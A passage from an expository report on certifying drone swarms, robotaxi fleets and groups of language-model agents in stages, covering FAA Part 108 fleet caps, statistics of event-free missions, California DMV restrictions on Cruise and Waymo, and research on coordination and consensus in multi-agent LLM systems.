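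Grounding only the drone that raised the alarm prevents one false alarm from grounding the whole group, and so does waiting until several monitors agree. But waiting delays the response, and agreement means little if the monitors share a fault, such as a satellite-navigation error that could set them all off together. The only direct evidence about such a fallback comes from triggering it for the whole group, so it makes sense to rehearse it in simulation at full size and then on hardware at the largest size the developer can afford.

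### The US Army's first swarm approvals

Military authorities had to approve swarm flights before they had a standard for doing so. *Airworthiness Qualification of UAS with Swarming Applications*, by Rimmer and Helton, describes the practice of the US Army office that judges whether the Army's drones are fit to fly. The article probably dates from 2019 or 2020, because it calls the Army's development command CCDC, an abbreviation the command soon replaced. It is therefore evidence of how the office started, but a poor guide to its current rules.

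No standard criteria for swarming existed at that time. All the Army's drones had "level 3" airworthiness releases, which let them fly without meeting the requirements for full qualification. The office relied on flight demonstrations, aircraft inspections and risk assessments instead of the traditional documents, and it approved missions within prescribed limits. For swarms, it also considered what happens when the control link or the software fails, and how the aircraft keep a safe distance from one another.

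Rimmer and Helton report that over the preceding year the office had evaluated small vertical-take-off drones in several successful flights, with fewer than 100 aircraft within 5 kilometres. Those two numbers barely constrain the density. If 99 drones were spread evenly over a circle with a radius of 5 kilometres, there would be little more than one per square kilometre, but all 99 could also be over one field. Adjustable settings in the flight controllers kept the aircraft apart, so anyone reusing this evidence would need to know those settings as well as the count.

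### Part 108

The most detailed civil proposal for limiting drone fleets is Part 108, a rule for flights beyond the operator's sight that the FAA proposed in August 2025 (FAA, 2025). It covers flights at or below 400 feet by drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms), including their load.

The rule would create two kinds of approval, permits and certificates. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* ("beyond visual line of sight"), a permit would cover lower-risk work with a limited fleet, and the agency could issue it promptly. A company would need a certificate if the size, weight, speed or number of its aircraft made the work riskier. The FAA would then review the operation thoroughly, supervise it more closely, and require a training programme and a safety management system (an organised way of finding and controlling risks).

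The table gives the main permit limits from DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025). The last column gives the most densely populated category of area the drones may fly over, from 1 (remote) to 5 (city centres).

| Use | Most active aircraft | Most weight per aircraft | Highest population category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package delivery | 100 | 55 lb | 3 |
| Demonstrations | 50 | 110 lb | 2 |
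| Aerial surveying | 25 | 110 lb | 3 |
| Civic interest, such as public safety | 25 | 110 lb | 3 |
| Agriculture | 10 or 25 | 1,320 lb | 1 |
| Training | 10 | 1,320 lb | 1 |
| Recreation | 1 | 55 lb | 3 |
| Flight testing | no limit | 1,320 lb | 1 |

The summaries give different limits for agriculture. DLA Piper gives 10 aircraft, while another law firm, Pillsbury (2025), and the surveying company Woolpert's *Part 108* both give 25.

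The FAA caps fleet sizes on the grounds that a larger fleet carries more risk and so needs closer review. Its fact sheet does not explain how the FAA chose any of the numbers, but the table suggests that the agency was mainly concerned about people on the ground. Test flights may involve any number of heavy aircraft because almost nobody lives underneath. Delivery drones have to be light, and Supply Chain Dive reports that the FAA expects permit holders to make most deliveries within housing developments.

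"Density" in Part 108 means people per unit of area. Neither the fact sheet nor Pillsbury's summary includes a limit on the density of the drones themselves or on their message load. Operators would have to ensure adequate radio coverage, plan for lost connections, and get approval for each area, including its boundaries and approximate number of daily flights. Manufacturers would set weather and speed limits, which operators would have to obey.

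The caps do not directly limit N either. In its comments, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce explains that "active aircraft" are those an operator is using and has listed on its permit application. A company would comply whether it kept ten drones in each of ten towns or flew all 100 over one suburb, and two companies could fly 200 over the same suburb.

Part 108 leaves most of that problem to automated data service providers, companies that the FAA would approve to help keep drones apart from one another and from crewed aircraft. An operator could hire a provider or act as its own. The arrangement resembles air traffic control, and if both companies in the suburb use the same provider, one fault could affect all 200 drones. Operators would have to report such failures to the FAA, but only afterwards, so a group certificate would need to state what the drones do during a failure.

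A company with a certificate can have far more aircraft than the permits allow. The delivery company Wing already operates under the FAA's older rules for air carriers. An environmental decision by the FAA (2026) describes Wing's plan for up to 75 "nests" around Houston with up to 24 drones in each, or 1,800 in total. Each nest would serve its own area so that flights do not concentrate around any one nest. A maximum of 24 drones per nest comes closer to limiting local crowding than a cap on the company's whole fleet would, although the decision is not a finding about the fleet's safety.

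### How many drones per supervisor

Part 108 would set no single ratio of drones to people. The FAA would judge proposals to fly several drones case by case. Certificate holders would need an operations supervisor, who is responsible for overall safety, and flight coordinators, who oversee the flights and step in if necessary.

Zoldi's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* reports that speakers at an industry summit found the FAA's proposed limits on drone supervision inconsistent. One person could supervise a whole fleet in some circumstances, for example if the system has passed a validation check, but under some permits could supervise only one drone, even if it flies itself. Some utilities and public agencies already run hundreds of drones from a central point under waivers, and they would have to cut back.

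Because the ratio of drones to operators depends so much on the task, it makes sense to judge each case separately, provided that applicants disclose how often each drone needs an operator's help and for how long.

The coordinators would also have fewer ways to help. According to a later DLA Piper note on the public comments (2025), industry groups complained that the rule effectively excludes traditional manual control. Coordinators would instead give high-level commands through automated systems. Nobody could fly a hundred drones by hand in an emergency, but under the rule the automatic fallback has to work even when only one drone is in trouble.

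### The rule's status in December 2026

Part 108 is not yet in force. When the FAA submitted the final text for review in July 2026, Harrison noted that its contents were not public, so the caps may have changed. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the FAA missed Congress's 7 December deadline and that the text was still with the White House's regulatory review office the next morning.

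The most discussed dispute since the proposal is over right of way between drones and crewed aircraft. In January 2026, the FAA reopened public comment on this subject and on the equipment that makes aircraft visible to one another. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the US Government Accountability Office later found gaps in the FAA's plans for communications and collision avoidance between the two kinds of aircraft. According to FAA documents, package deliveries will continue under the air-carrier rules until the FAA issues the Part 108 rule and completes some preparatory work.

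### Are the caps arbitrary?

Drone companies object to the caps. In Zoldi's *Grounded or Cleared for Takeoff?*, industry experts call the 100-aircraft threshold arbitrary and warn of "regulatory cliffs", where buying a 101st drone would subject a company to much more demanding rules while adding hardly any risk. They also argue that fleet size is a poor proxy for complexity, since a company with many drones in a thinly populated region may pose less risk than one with fewer drones in a dense city.

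The cap can be defended against the complaint that it creates a cliff. It sets the point at which the FAA asks for more evidence, which doesn't require the 101st drone to be dangerous, and any such threshold will separate two companies that are nearly alike. A count is also easy to check and hard to dispute, which matters for a permit that the agency wants to issue quickly.

That answer justifies having a threshold, but not setting it at 100 or using the same number in every region. The companies are largely right that one number does not suit every region, for the same reason that a cap of 40 failed in the quarry. They propose making the thresholds depend on the nature and risk of the operation. If the FAA did this by raising the caps for sparse areas without limiting local crowding or the load on shared services, it would fix the cases where the cap is too strict but not those where it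 is too lax.

The experts' practical concern about certification delays is harder to dismiss. One participant needed 16 months to get a certificate under the air-carrier rules, which was considered fast. A company that wins a contract requiring twice as many drones can't wait that long, and with a single threshold at 100 drones, it has no intermediate approval to apply for.

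## Incremental certification

Under incremental certification, an authority approves a system in steps, so a company could apply for intermediate approvals. The authority uses the evidence gathered within one set of limits to decide whether to allow wider ones. The limits may cover the number of agents, where and in what weather they operate, and how much supervision they have.

Incremental certification differs from approving the parts of a system separately. For example, the FAA's (2022) airworthiness criteria for one type of drone rely on durability and reliability testing, which can show that each drone is sound but provides no evidence about a group. Incremental certification also differs from re-approval after a software update, where the system changes but its limits usually stay the same.

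A company can also just add machines as demand grows. Waymo's fleet outgrew the confirmation checks from its early deployment, and this became obvious only during the San Francisco blackout. Gradual growth counts as incremental certification only if an authority must examine the evidence and decide before each increase.

### One step in full

Suppose an authority has approved a group of 10 inspection drones with one operator, and the developer wants to fly 20 and later 40. Before flying 20, the developer predicts in writing that channel use and the operator's workload will double. The developer also predicts that close approaches will rise in proportion to the number of pairs of drones, which increases from 45 to 190.

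The authority then allows 300 missions with 20 drones. It decides in advance which results would lead it to widen, keep or narrow the limit.

| Quantity | Measured with 10 drones | Predicted for 20 | Measured with 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of channel used | 16% | 32% | 33% |
| Time the operator is busy | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Close approaches in 300 missions | 30 | 127 | 260 |
| Collisions in 300 missions | 0 | 0 | 0 |

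There were twice as many close approaches as predicted, too large a difference to attribute to chance, so the developer's explanation is wrong or incomplete. The drones may tend to return for charging at the same time. Although an authority that looked only at collisions would now approve 40 drones, the limit should stay at 20 until the developer finds the cause and makes a prediction that another trial confirms. If close approaches grew by the same factor again, 40 drones would have seven or eight on every mission.

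If two drones collided, the authority could go back to 10 drones, or keep 20 but ban them from the area where the collision happened. Going back to 10 is usually safe because the evidence for that size already exists, but it needs more thought if the software has changed since that evidence was collected or if the group needs a minimum number of drones.

The decision depends on the quality of the flight records. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a safety monitor that can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by not intervening when it should. They find that if a log counts failures without recording their type, even a deliberately cautious estimate can be dangerously optimistic. For a swarm, the log would also need to record the number of drones in the air, their density and the channel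 load at the time of each failure.

### Dynamic certification

Dynamic certification is a proposal for approving autonomous systems in general, step by step. An authority would approve specific uses in specific contexts, such as delivering parcels in a suburb, and revise the list as evidence comes in. The proposal is modelled on drug regulation, where a medicine is first available only for limited use under close oversight.

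Testing has three stages. Early-phase testing takes place in a laboratory or on a computer. In transitional testing, engineers put the system into difficult real situations to find out where it fails. Confirmatory testing is supervised use under the conditions the authority has approved. A system can move back a stage as well as forward, and engineers can change its design at any stage.

The worked example has a delivery drone and a delivery robot on the ground. If the drone loses its radio connection, it must land wherever it is, which is hazardous when the robot is in the same place. Engineers model the streets as a grid. At each step the drone loses its connection with probability p₁, and once grounded it regains the connection with probability p₂. A program works out the best route and the chance of delivering the parcel without landing on the robot.

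At first the engineers know neither probability and assume that the two are equal. On that assumption, the drone succeeds at least 93% of the time. If field tests show that the probabilities differ, the engineers recalculate with the model. They might then approve only places where p₁ is at most 0.15, and either fit a better radio or add signal towers elsewhere.

In a city with flat roofs, the drone can wait on a roof until the way is clear, so it can avoid the robot whatever the two probabilities are. But the wait may be long, so the engineers would have to add the drone's battery to the model.

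This clearly explains how a test result can change an operating limit, but the example has only one drone. The context could also include the number of drones. For instance, if each extra drone on the network raised p₁ by half a percentage point, a ceiling of 0.15 would allow 30 drones. A harder problem is that a model of one drone cannot represent the risk that 30 drones might lose their connections together and land on one another.

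Supporters of dynamic certification do not regard the size of formal models as an obstacle, because the model has to provide only part of the proof and testing can provide the rest. This is reasonable for one drone, but for a swarm, testing would have to cover most of the interactions between drones, which are the main reason for certifying the group in steps.

### Schemes for swarms

In *Certifying Unmanned Systems*, Stensrud, Berby and colleagues (2025) at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment propose a certification template based on their own swarm, Valkyrie. The swarm has four types of drone that can search an area without communication or work in pairs to locate a target. The template is built around the five-day operator course described earlier and combines analysis, demonstrations, tests and simulation.

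Each flight in the course adds one learning objective. On the first day, students fly a single drone by hand within sight. On the second, they learn to set up the swarm and handle emergencies, and by the fourth they are expected to carry out a mission on their own. In the practice exam, operators launch one drone, then a second and a third.

These steps let the operator do more, but they do not test whether the system still works with more drones. Military authorities had to approve Valkyrie separately. Still, the researchers report that treating Valkyrie as a separate entity in the laboratory led to poor performance and potential failure in the field, which supports testing the swarm and its operators together.

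Britain's Civil Aviation Authority pays more attention to the number of drones. Its *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Rotary Wing Swarm Operations* (2022) sets requirements for swarms that stay within the pilot's sight. "Swarm" here means any drones under collective control, including those in light shows. Applicants must state how many drones they will fly, and must fly no more than the job requires. The regulator reasons that extra drones are more likely to hit somebody and increase the potential for radio interference and loss of control.

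Applicants also have to explain how crew size increases with the number of drones, identify each single point of failure, and demonstrate the operation and its emergency procedures to the regulator's staff. They cannot rely on "return to home" to end a flight in an emergency, which is sensible because many drones could converge on a few landing places.

Neither scheme increases the size of the swarm in steps, but the British one already has a stated number, a safety case and an observed flight, which are most of what a step requires. The regulator could add a review after a fixed number of missions, with predictions for the next swarm size. A developer could use AERoS to organise the safety case for each step.

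### What event-free missions prove

Suppose a group completes 300 missions without an event, meaning whatever the authority most wants to prevent, such as a collision. If the true event rate were 1% per mission, the chance of such a clean record would be

0.99^300 = 4.9%

and it would be smaller still if the rate were higher. Engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. (A handy approximation is to divide 3 by the number of event-free missions.) This assumes that the missions are independent and resemble the ones the group will fly in service.

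Repeating the trial at four sizes takes a lot of flying.

| Agents | Event-free missions | Agent-flights |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 300 | 6,000 |
| 40 | 300 | 12,000 |
| 80 | 300 | 24,000 |
| 160 | 300 | 48,000 |
| Total | 1,200 | 90,000 |

A developer could truthfully advertise 90,000 flights without an event. That would be strong evidence about faults that affect one drone at a time. But for an event that involves the whole group, such as a saturated channel, each mission counts only once, so the developer still has only 300 missions of evidence at any one group size.

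Tests with 160 agents provide no direct evidence about a swarm of 320. If the event rate rises in proportion to the number of pairs of agents, a rate of 1% at 160 agents becomes about 4% at 320. If the swarm's behaviour changes at a threshold between those sizes, the rate at 320 can't be predicted from the rate at 160.

The smaller trials add little statistical evidence. If larger groups are never safer than smaller ones, 300 clean missions with 160 agents would be enough to support the 1% claim for groups of 20, 40 and 80 as well. Starting small is still useful because it puts fewer machines at risk if the design is bad, and measurements at several sizes let engineers test their predictions.

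A rule that allows no events would also stop many good designs. A group with a true event rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the permitted rate, has only a 30% chance of completing all 1,200 missions without an event. The authority could allow one event at each size, but it would then need 473 missions at each size for the same confidence.

Whoever runs the trial has to choose between these rules before it starts. If they begin with the 300-mission rule and extend the trial to 473 missions only when an event occurs, a group with a 1% event rate has a 7.5% chance of passing instead of 5%.

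A 1% chance of a serious accident per mission is far too high. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000 missions, a developer needs about 300,000 missions without a serious accident at each system size. At ten missions a day, that takes 82 years per size.

### Reusing past safe operation

Airliners are also certified after far fewer flights than the fleet will make in service. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that the Airbus A320 family had made more than 62 million flights, whereas flight tests before certification might provide only about a thousand. It argues that the first approval needs to justify confidence only in, say, the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. Those six months then provide evidence for the next six, with a larger fleet.

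To calculate how much confidence each period adds, an assessor needs the probability that a group which passed the trial is safe. The 95% in the previous calculation describes how rarely an unsafe group would pass, which is a different probability. Bayesian inference can provide the probability that the group is safe, but it requires a starting belief about every possible event rate, which is hard to justify in detail. Conservative Bayesian inference, the method in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), requires only a partial belief and uses the most cautious result given by any starting belief consistent with it.

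*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) applies this method to growing fleets of autonomous vehicles. The partial belief is the probability that the design has no dangerous fault. Suppose engineers put that probability at 90% and the system then completes 300 missions without a mishap.

In the worst case, the other 10% consists of designs that have a mishap about once in 800 missions. Such a design has a 69% chance of completing 300 missions without a mishap, but an 84% chance of a mishap in the next 1,500. Together, these figures give a 94% probability that the next 1,500 missions will be free of mishaps.

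Bishop and colleagues define the "confidence horizon" as the amount of future operation that meets a required level of confidence. The table shows the horizon for 95% confidence after 300 clean missions.

| Prior belief that there is no dangerous fault | Confidence horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 60 missions |
| 82% | 300 missions |
| 92% | 1,500 missions |
| 93% | 3,000 missions |

The result depends heavily on the engineers' confidence before the first mission. Raising that confidence from 82% to 93% makes the horizon ten times as long, so an authority should examine the basis for it at least as closely as the flight records.

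A growing fleet also reaches the end of its horizon sooner. With a prior belief of 92%, one clean year with a fixed fleet supports confidence in the next five years. If the company adds vehicles at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of time. It reaches six times its first-year total after √6 (about 2.45) years, so the horizon after the first year is less than a year and a half.

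An authority could use this to set how fast a fleet grows. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, a company runs five vehicles for two years and then adds ten a month, which cuts the horizon to 10 months. If it adds only three a month for the first year of expansion, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months.

All of this assumes that the probability of a mishap on each trip stays the same as the fleet grows. Bishop and colleagues say this is certain only if neither the vehicle nor its use changes. They think the assumption is plausible for a heavy truck in a mine, and suggest that public roads may even become safer as autonomous vehicles replace human drivers.

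Adding agents to a swarm changes its conditions of use. A design may have no dangerous fault with 20 drones but a serious one with 63, when the communication channel overflows. The 92% would therefore have to be the probability that the design has no dangerous fault at the larger size. Failure-free missions with 20 drones can't establish that, so the evidence has to come from a proof, a simulator that includes the relevant effects, or stress tests of shared resources.

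A later method gives old evidence partial credit when conditions change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, give the example of a vehicle that has driven safely through winter and will now drive in summer. The assessor in this example is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones.

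This would suit a swarm that is shrinking or spreading out, since there may be good reasons to think the new conditions are no worse. For a growing swarm, contention, workload and crowding are reasons to expect them to be worse. An assessor who assumed 90% confidence would be assuming most of what the next step is meant to test.

### California's robotaxi permits

California has the best-known system of stepwise approval for autonomous vehicles. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply for commercial deployment. It must complete 50,000 miles of testing at each phase, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles, and prepare a safety case. The state's utilities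 commission separately regulates passenger services.

The mileage requirement is a basic check and proves little about rare accidents. Completing all 50,000 miles without an event would show, with 95% confidence, only that events happen less often than about once every 17,000 miles. US drivers have roughly one fatal accident per 100 million miles. The safety case therefore has to provide most of the assurance.

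The stages differ in who is in the car and whether the service is commercial, not in fleet size. Ten cars that drive 5,000 miles each meet the mileage requirement, and so do 100 cars that drive 500 miles each, but only the larger fleet would reveal much about queues for remote help.

The DMV can instead limit fleet size through its enforcement powers, which let it restrict the number of vehicles, their location, their speed and the weather they drive in when public safety requires it. The rules also require companies to answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds, and to direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order. Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* dates these emergency-response provisions to 1 July 2026. The provisions address problems from the San Francisco blackout, such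 as the long waits on Waymo's hotline, and should get harder to meet as a fleet grows.

California had already persuaded one operator to shrink its fleet before these rules existed. On 11 August 2023, about ten Cruise cars stalled in San Francisco's North Beach. Six days later, a Cruise robotaxi carrying a passenger collided with a fire engine in the city. The next day the DMV asked Cruise to halve its active fleet, and the company agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night. In October, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit.

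Halving the fleet quickly reduced the public's exposure while the DMV investigated. It would also have eased any problem that grew with the number of cars, such as traffic jams or slow remote assistance. But each remaining car was as likely as before to react wrongly to a fire engine.

The California DMV's latest restriction matches the problem more closely. On 11 November 2026, the department barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The ban came after three of the cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 and another incident involved highway patrol vehicles. The cars can still use surface streets. To return to the freeways, Waymo must provide evidence that they can detect and respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

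Waymo had already paused freeway rides nationwide in May over construction zones, and resumed in late July after updating its software. The DMV says the new incidents occurred despite those corrective actions. In terms of a certification step, the limits widened again before anyone had established that the fix worked. (That three cars entered the same closure also suggests a shared cause.)

### Thresholds between steps

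One objection to certifying in steps is that a group can behave well at one size and fail at the next. In the contention example, 40 drones use 64% of the channel's capacity, and their messages take about 3 milliseconds. Eighty would need 128%, so the channel would fail.

Engineers who measure channel use as well as mission success would notice the swarm approaching the threshold at which its behaviour changes. They can also imitate part of the next increase in swarm size without adding drones, by doubling the message rate, halving the number of operators or flying the drones closer together. These tests are cheap, and they let engineers look for the threshold before a larger swarm crosses it.

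Incremental certification works only for mechanisms that somebody has thought of. The first missions at each new swarm size are therefore experiments, and should take place on an empty site with a fallback ready for every drone.

Smaller steps reduce how far a group can overshoot a threshold, but they require more missions. At 300 missions per step, going from 20 agents to 160 takes 900 missions if the group doubles at each step (three steps) and 6,600 if it grows by 10% (22 steps).

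### Software updates

Evidence from one version of the software may not apply to the next. Suppose a company flies ten missions a day and updates its software every month. It completes about 300 missions between updates, so if every update invalidates the earlier evidence, the company can never show an event rate much below 1%.

Bishop and colleagues reply that old evidence remains usable if the developer can show convincingly that a change did not reduce safety. A correction to a battery display might qualify, but a new collision-avoidance program would not, nor would new pursuit software of the kind that altered the scaling curves in Clark and colleagues' simulations. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software changes for future work, so their exchange rate of 1,000 old scenarios for 120 new ones does not yet cover them.

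A practical compromise is to freeze most of the software during a step, allow urgent security fixes, and save larger changes for the start of the next step. After a major change, the group could repeat a shorter trial at each earlier size before returning to its previous limit. This slows development, but a system whose interaction rules change every month isn't stable enough to certify.

### Time and cost

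Strigini (2021) cites a RAND calculation that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than the average US driver's. This would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, so repeating such a test at every fleet size is not feasible.

A single approval at full size would need the same evidence as incremental certification but would have less of it. Incremental certification acknowledges the uncertainty that a single approval overlooks. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt on Arguments for High Dependability*, give the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of how badly an assessment made before operation can go wrong.

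Strigini (2025) shows how much a little doubt matters. Suppose an argument puts the probability of a mishap at one in 10 million per mission, and the assessor is 90% sure that the argument is right. If it is wrong, the probability may be as high as one in 100. The overall probability is then about

0.9 × 0.0000001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001

or one in 1,000, which is 10,000 times the original claim. A period of closely monitored operation reduces that doubt, and steps limit how many machines are exposed to it in the meantime.

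Certifying in steps can also offset some of its cost, because a company with approval for 40 drones can earn money with them while it gathers evidence for 80. Engineers can learn faster from frequent events, such as close approaches, than from collisions. But they still have to show that the frequent events predict the rare ones, which Bishop and colleagues describe as a major concern for autonomous vehicles.

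### Pressure against narrowing

A scheme that allows limits to be narrowed as well as widened might in practice only ever widen them. The company and its customers welcome a wider limit, but narrowing one leaves machines idle and may break contracts. The company that would lose money usually also collects the data.

The California cases show that an authority can narrow limits even for a large company. Waymo was providing more than half a million trips a week when it lost access to the freeways. The DMV acted after Waymo's cars had driven into construction zones, and the cut to Cruise's fleet followed a collision. Both cases are evidence that regulators respond to visible incidents, but weaker evidence that a regulator would cut a fleet because operators were getting too busy or close approaches were rising.

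The Civil Aviation Authority requires operators of drone swarms to state that the decision to abort a flight will always be free from commercial or contractual pressure. A similar rule could apply to decisions about the certificate. The authority would receive the raw logs, and the thresholds for narrowing the certificate would be fixed before the step begins. The pressure would remain, but it would be harder to dismiss a bad result afterwards.

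Approvals could also expire. For example, permission to fly 80 drones could lapse after six months, and the limit would return to 40 unless the company persuaded the authority to renew the approval. The authority would need enough staff to review renewals on time. Otherwise, it would either ground safe drones or renew approvals without reading the evidence.

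## Groups of language-model agents

A developer who needs 300 trials at every group size can run them much faster if the agents are software. A language-model agent is a program that sends a task to a large language model, such as GPT or Claude, and carries out the action in the reply, such as searching the web or editing a file. It then sends the result to the model and repeats the process until the task is finished.

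Live Science reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had used about 10,000 language-model agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, a mathematical question about how fluids flow. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have built artificial societies of up to hundreds of thousands of agents. Most controlled experiments on group size use far fewer. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) notes that research on software development seldom examines the number of agents, their coordination overhead and their performance together.

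### Coordination cost

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The six sets of tasks included financial analysis, web research, software repair and planning in the game Minecraft. The members of each team shared a total reasoning budget equal to that of a single agent.

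| | Extra turns | Tasks completed | Error growth in transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | none | 46.6% | 1 |
| Independent agents, answers combined | 58% | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Peers that debate | 263% | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Coordinator and subordinates | 285% | 46.3% | 4.4 |
| Coordinator, with some peer messages | 515% | 45.2% | 5.1 |

The 17.2 figure is an estimate, from the transcripts, of the extra work caused by coordination failures, not of the increase in failed tasks. Independent teams failed at 63% of their tasks and lone agents at 53%, an increase by a factor of about 1.2. The transcript figure did not help to predict success once the researchers had accounted for the other measures of coordination.

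The averages also combine tasks with very different results. Teams with a coordinator did 81% better than a lone agent at financial analysis, where one agent can read company filings while another reads the news. Independent teams did 70% worse than a lone agent at the Minecraft tasks, where each step depends on the one before.

Nearly all of these teams had four agents or fewer. In a separate test with up to nine, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to the number of turns a team of n agents takes:

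2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

The curve predicts 157 turns for ten agents. For a hundred, it would predict about 7,700, over a thousand times what a lone agent needs, but the data don't show that the curve holds that far.

In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) had one to eight copies of a model discuss exam questions in turn. With the larger Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models, accuracy tended to rise and then fall, as the universal scalability law predicts when agents have coordination overhead. More agents also make the conversation longer, which could lower accuracy by itself, so they repeated the test with filler text that kept the length constant. Qwen2.5's algebra score still rose from 61% with two agents to 73% with four, then fell to 65% with eight. But there were only 17 algebra questions, each asked three times, so the fall from the peak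 amounts to four answers out of 51. The same shape appeared in two other subjects, which makes it more believable, but the best group size is still very uncertain.

Results for larger groups conflict. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) reports that going from 10 to 20 agents can cause a complete breakdown in models that cooperate poorly. But in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026), groups of GPT-4.1-mini agents that organised themselves scored 0.964 for quality with 64 agents and 0.967 with 256, with no increase in coordination overhead. About 45% of the 256 agents chose to sit out, so the second score reflects the work of about 140 agents and a sensible way of leaving the rest idle.

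### When large groups fail to agree

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, looked for the size at which a group can no longer settle on a common choice. Each agent starts with one of two opinions at random, and neither opinion is better. The program picks one agent at a time, shows it everyone else's opinion and asks it to choose again. If m is the share holding opinion A minus the share holding B, the chance of choosing A is close to

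P(m) = ½ × [tanh(βm) + 1]

The number β measures how strongly the majority influences each agent. Suppose 60% of the group holds A, so m is 0.2. With β at 3.5, the next agent chooses A 80% of the time and the majority grows. With β at 1, the agent chooses A just under 60% of the time, so the majority does not tend to grow. Complete agreement within a reasonable time requires a larger β, about half the natural logarithm of N.

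In most models, β fell as the group grew, while the β needed for agreement rose. The two values met at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the required value at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested.

Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, repeated the measurement on six models and found no limit for the newest.

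| Model | Limit in De Marzo and colleagues | Limit in Itkin |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B (version 3, then 3.3) | about 30 | about 1,600 |
| GPT-4o | about 80 | about 900 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 | about 1,600 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | none up to 1,000 | not tested |
| DeepSeek | not tested | none |
| Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 | not tested | none |

The two columns use different standards. Itkin's limit is the group size at which β falls below 1 and even a lasting majority becomes impossible. DeepSeek's β stayed at about 1.9, so it never reached that limit, but by the stricter standard of complete agreement its limit would be about 45 agents.

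Itkin also found that when the prompt gave GPT-4o the number of agents on each side, as well as the list of opinions, β stopped falling and the limit disappeared. GPT-4o could reliably identify the more common opinion when that was all it was asked to do, so the likely cause of the limit is that it reads a long list less reliably while making a choice. One extra sentence in a prompt can therefore remove a limit on group size, and presumably an edit could bring one back. An approval for such a group would have to specify the exact wording of the prompts as well as the model.

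### When a group agrees on the wrong thing

Agreement can also be harmful. Flint and colleagues simulated agents that meet in pairs and choose between two words, scoring points when they match. To simulate groups of about 10,000, the researchers first extracted each model's probability of choosing each word for every possible memory of recent rounds. The simulation then looked up these probabilities instead of running the model again.

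Larger groups were more predictable. For one pair of words, the share of GPT-4o groups that settled on the favoured word rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and 100% across four increasing group sizes. But the favoured word was not always the one a single agent preferred. With another pair, Llama 3.1 groups of six or more tended towards the word a single agent would usually reject. A trial with five agents would have missed this.

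Once a group is large enough for the outcome to be certain, adding agents mostly changes nothing, so this size resembles a cutoff. It ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. For two word pairs, however, beyond a certain size Llama groups became less likely to reach any consensus, so predictable behaviour at one size does not guarantee predictable behaviour at a larger one.

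A group's final opinion can also depend on how many members hold each opinion at the start. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions, this time including opinions that the models favour. A group of 50 that would choose A from an even split can remain at B if enough members start there. They call such a group "misaligned", meaning only that it holds the opinion opposite to its usual preference. They calculate that this state can persist for about 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemini and 30% with ChatGPT.

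In one trial, 35 agents programmed never to change their opinion joined a group of 50 and later left, but the original 50 kept the newcomers' opinion. A tester who always started trials from an even split would never see this effect, however many trials they ran.

### Why copies make the same mistakes

Copies of a language model have identical parameters, so they share any gaps in knowledge and any tendency to misinterpret certain kinds of question that training left. Their answers differ only because of random choices in generating text and differences in their instructions and other input. Models from different companies are less alike, but they are trained on much of the same public text.

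*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. If a question has three equally tempting wrong answers, this rate would be one third for independent models. It was 97% for two closely related Llama models on one set of tests. Across 349 models on another set, sharing a developer was associated with a rate 6.6 percentage points higher, and sharing an architecture with a rate 7.6 points higher. More accurate models also agreed more often when wrong, so replacing every agent with a better model may reduce errors but make the remaining ones more likely to coincide.

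A formula from survey statistics converts correlated agents into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

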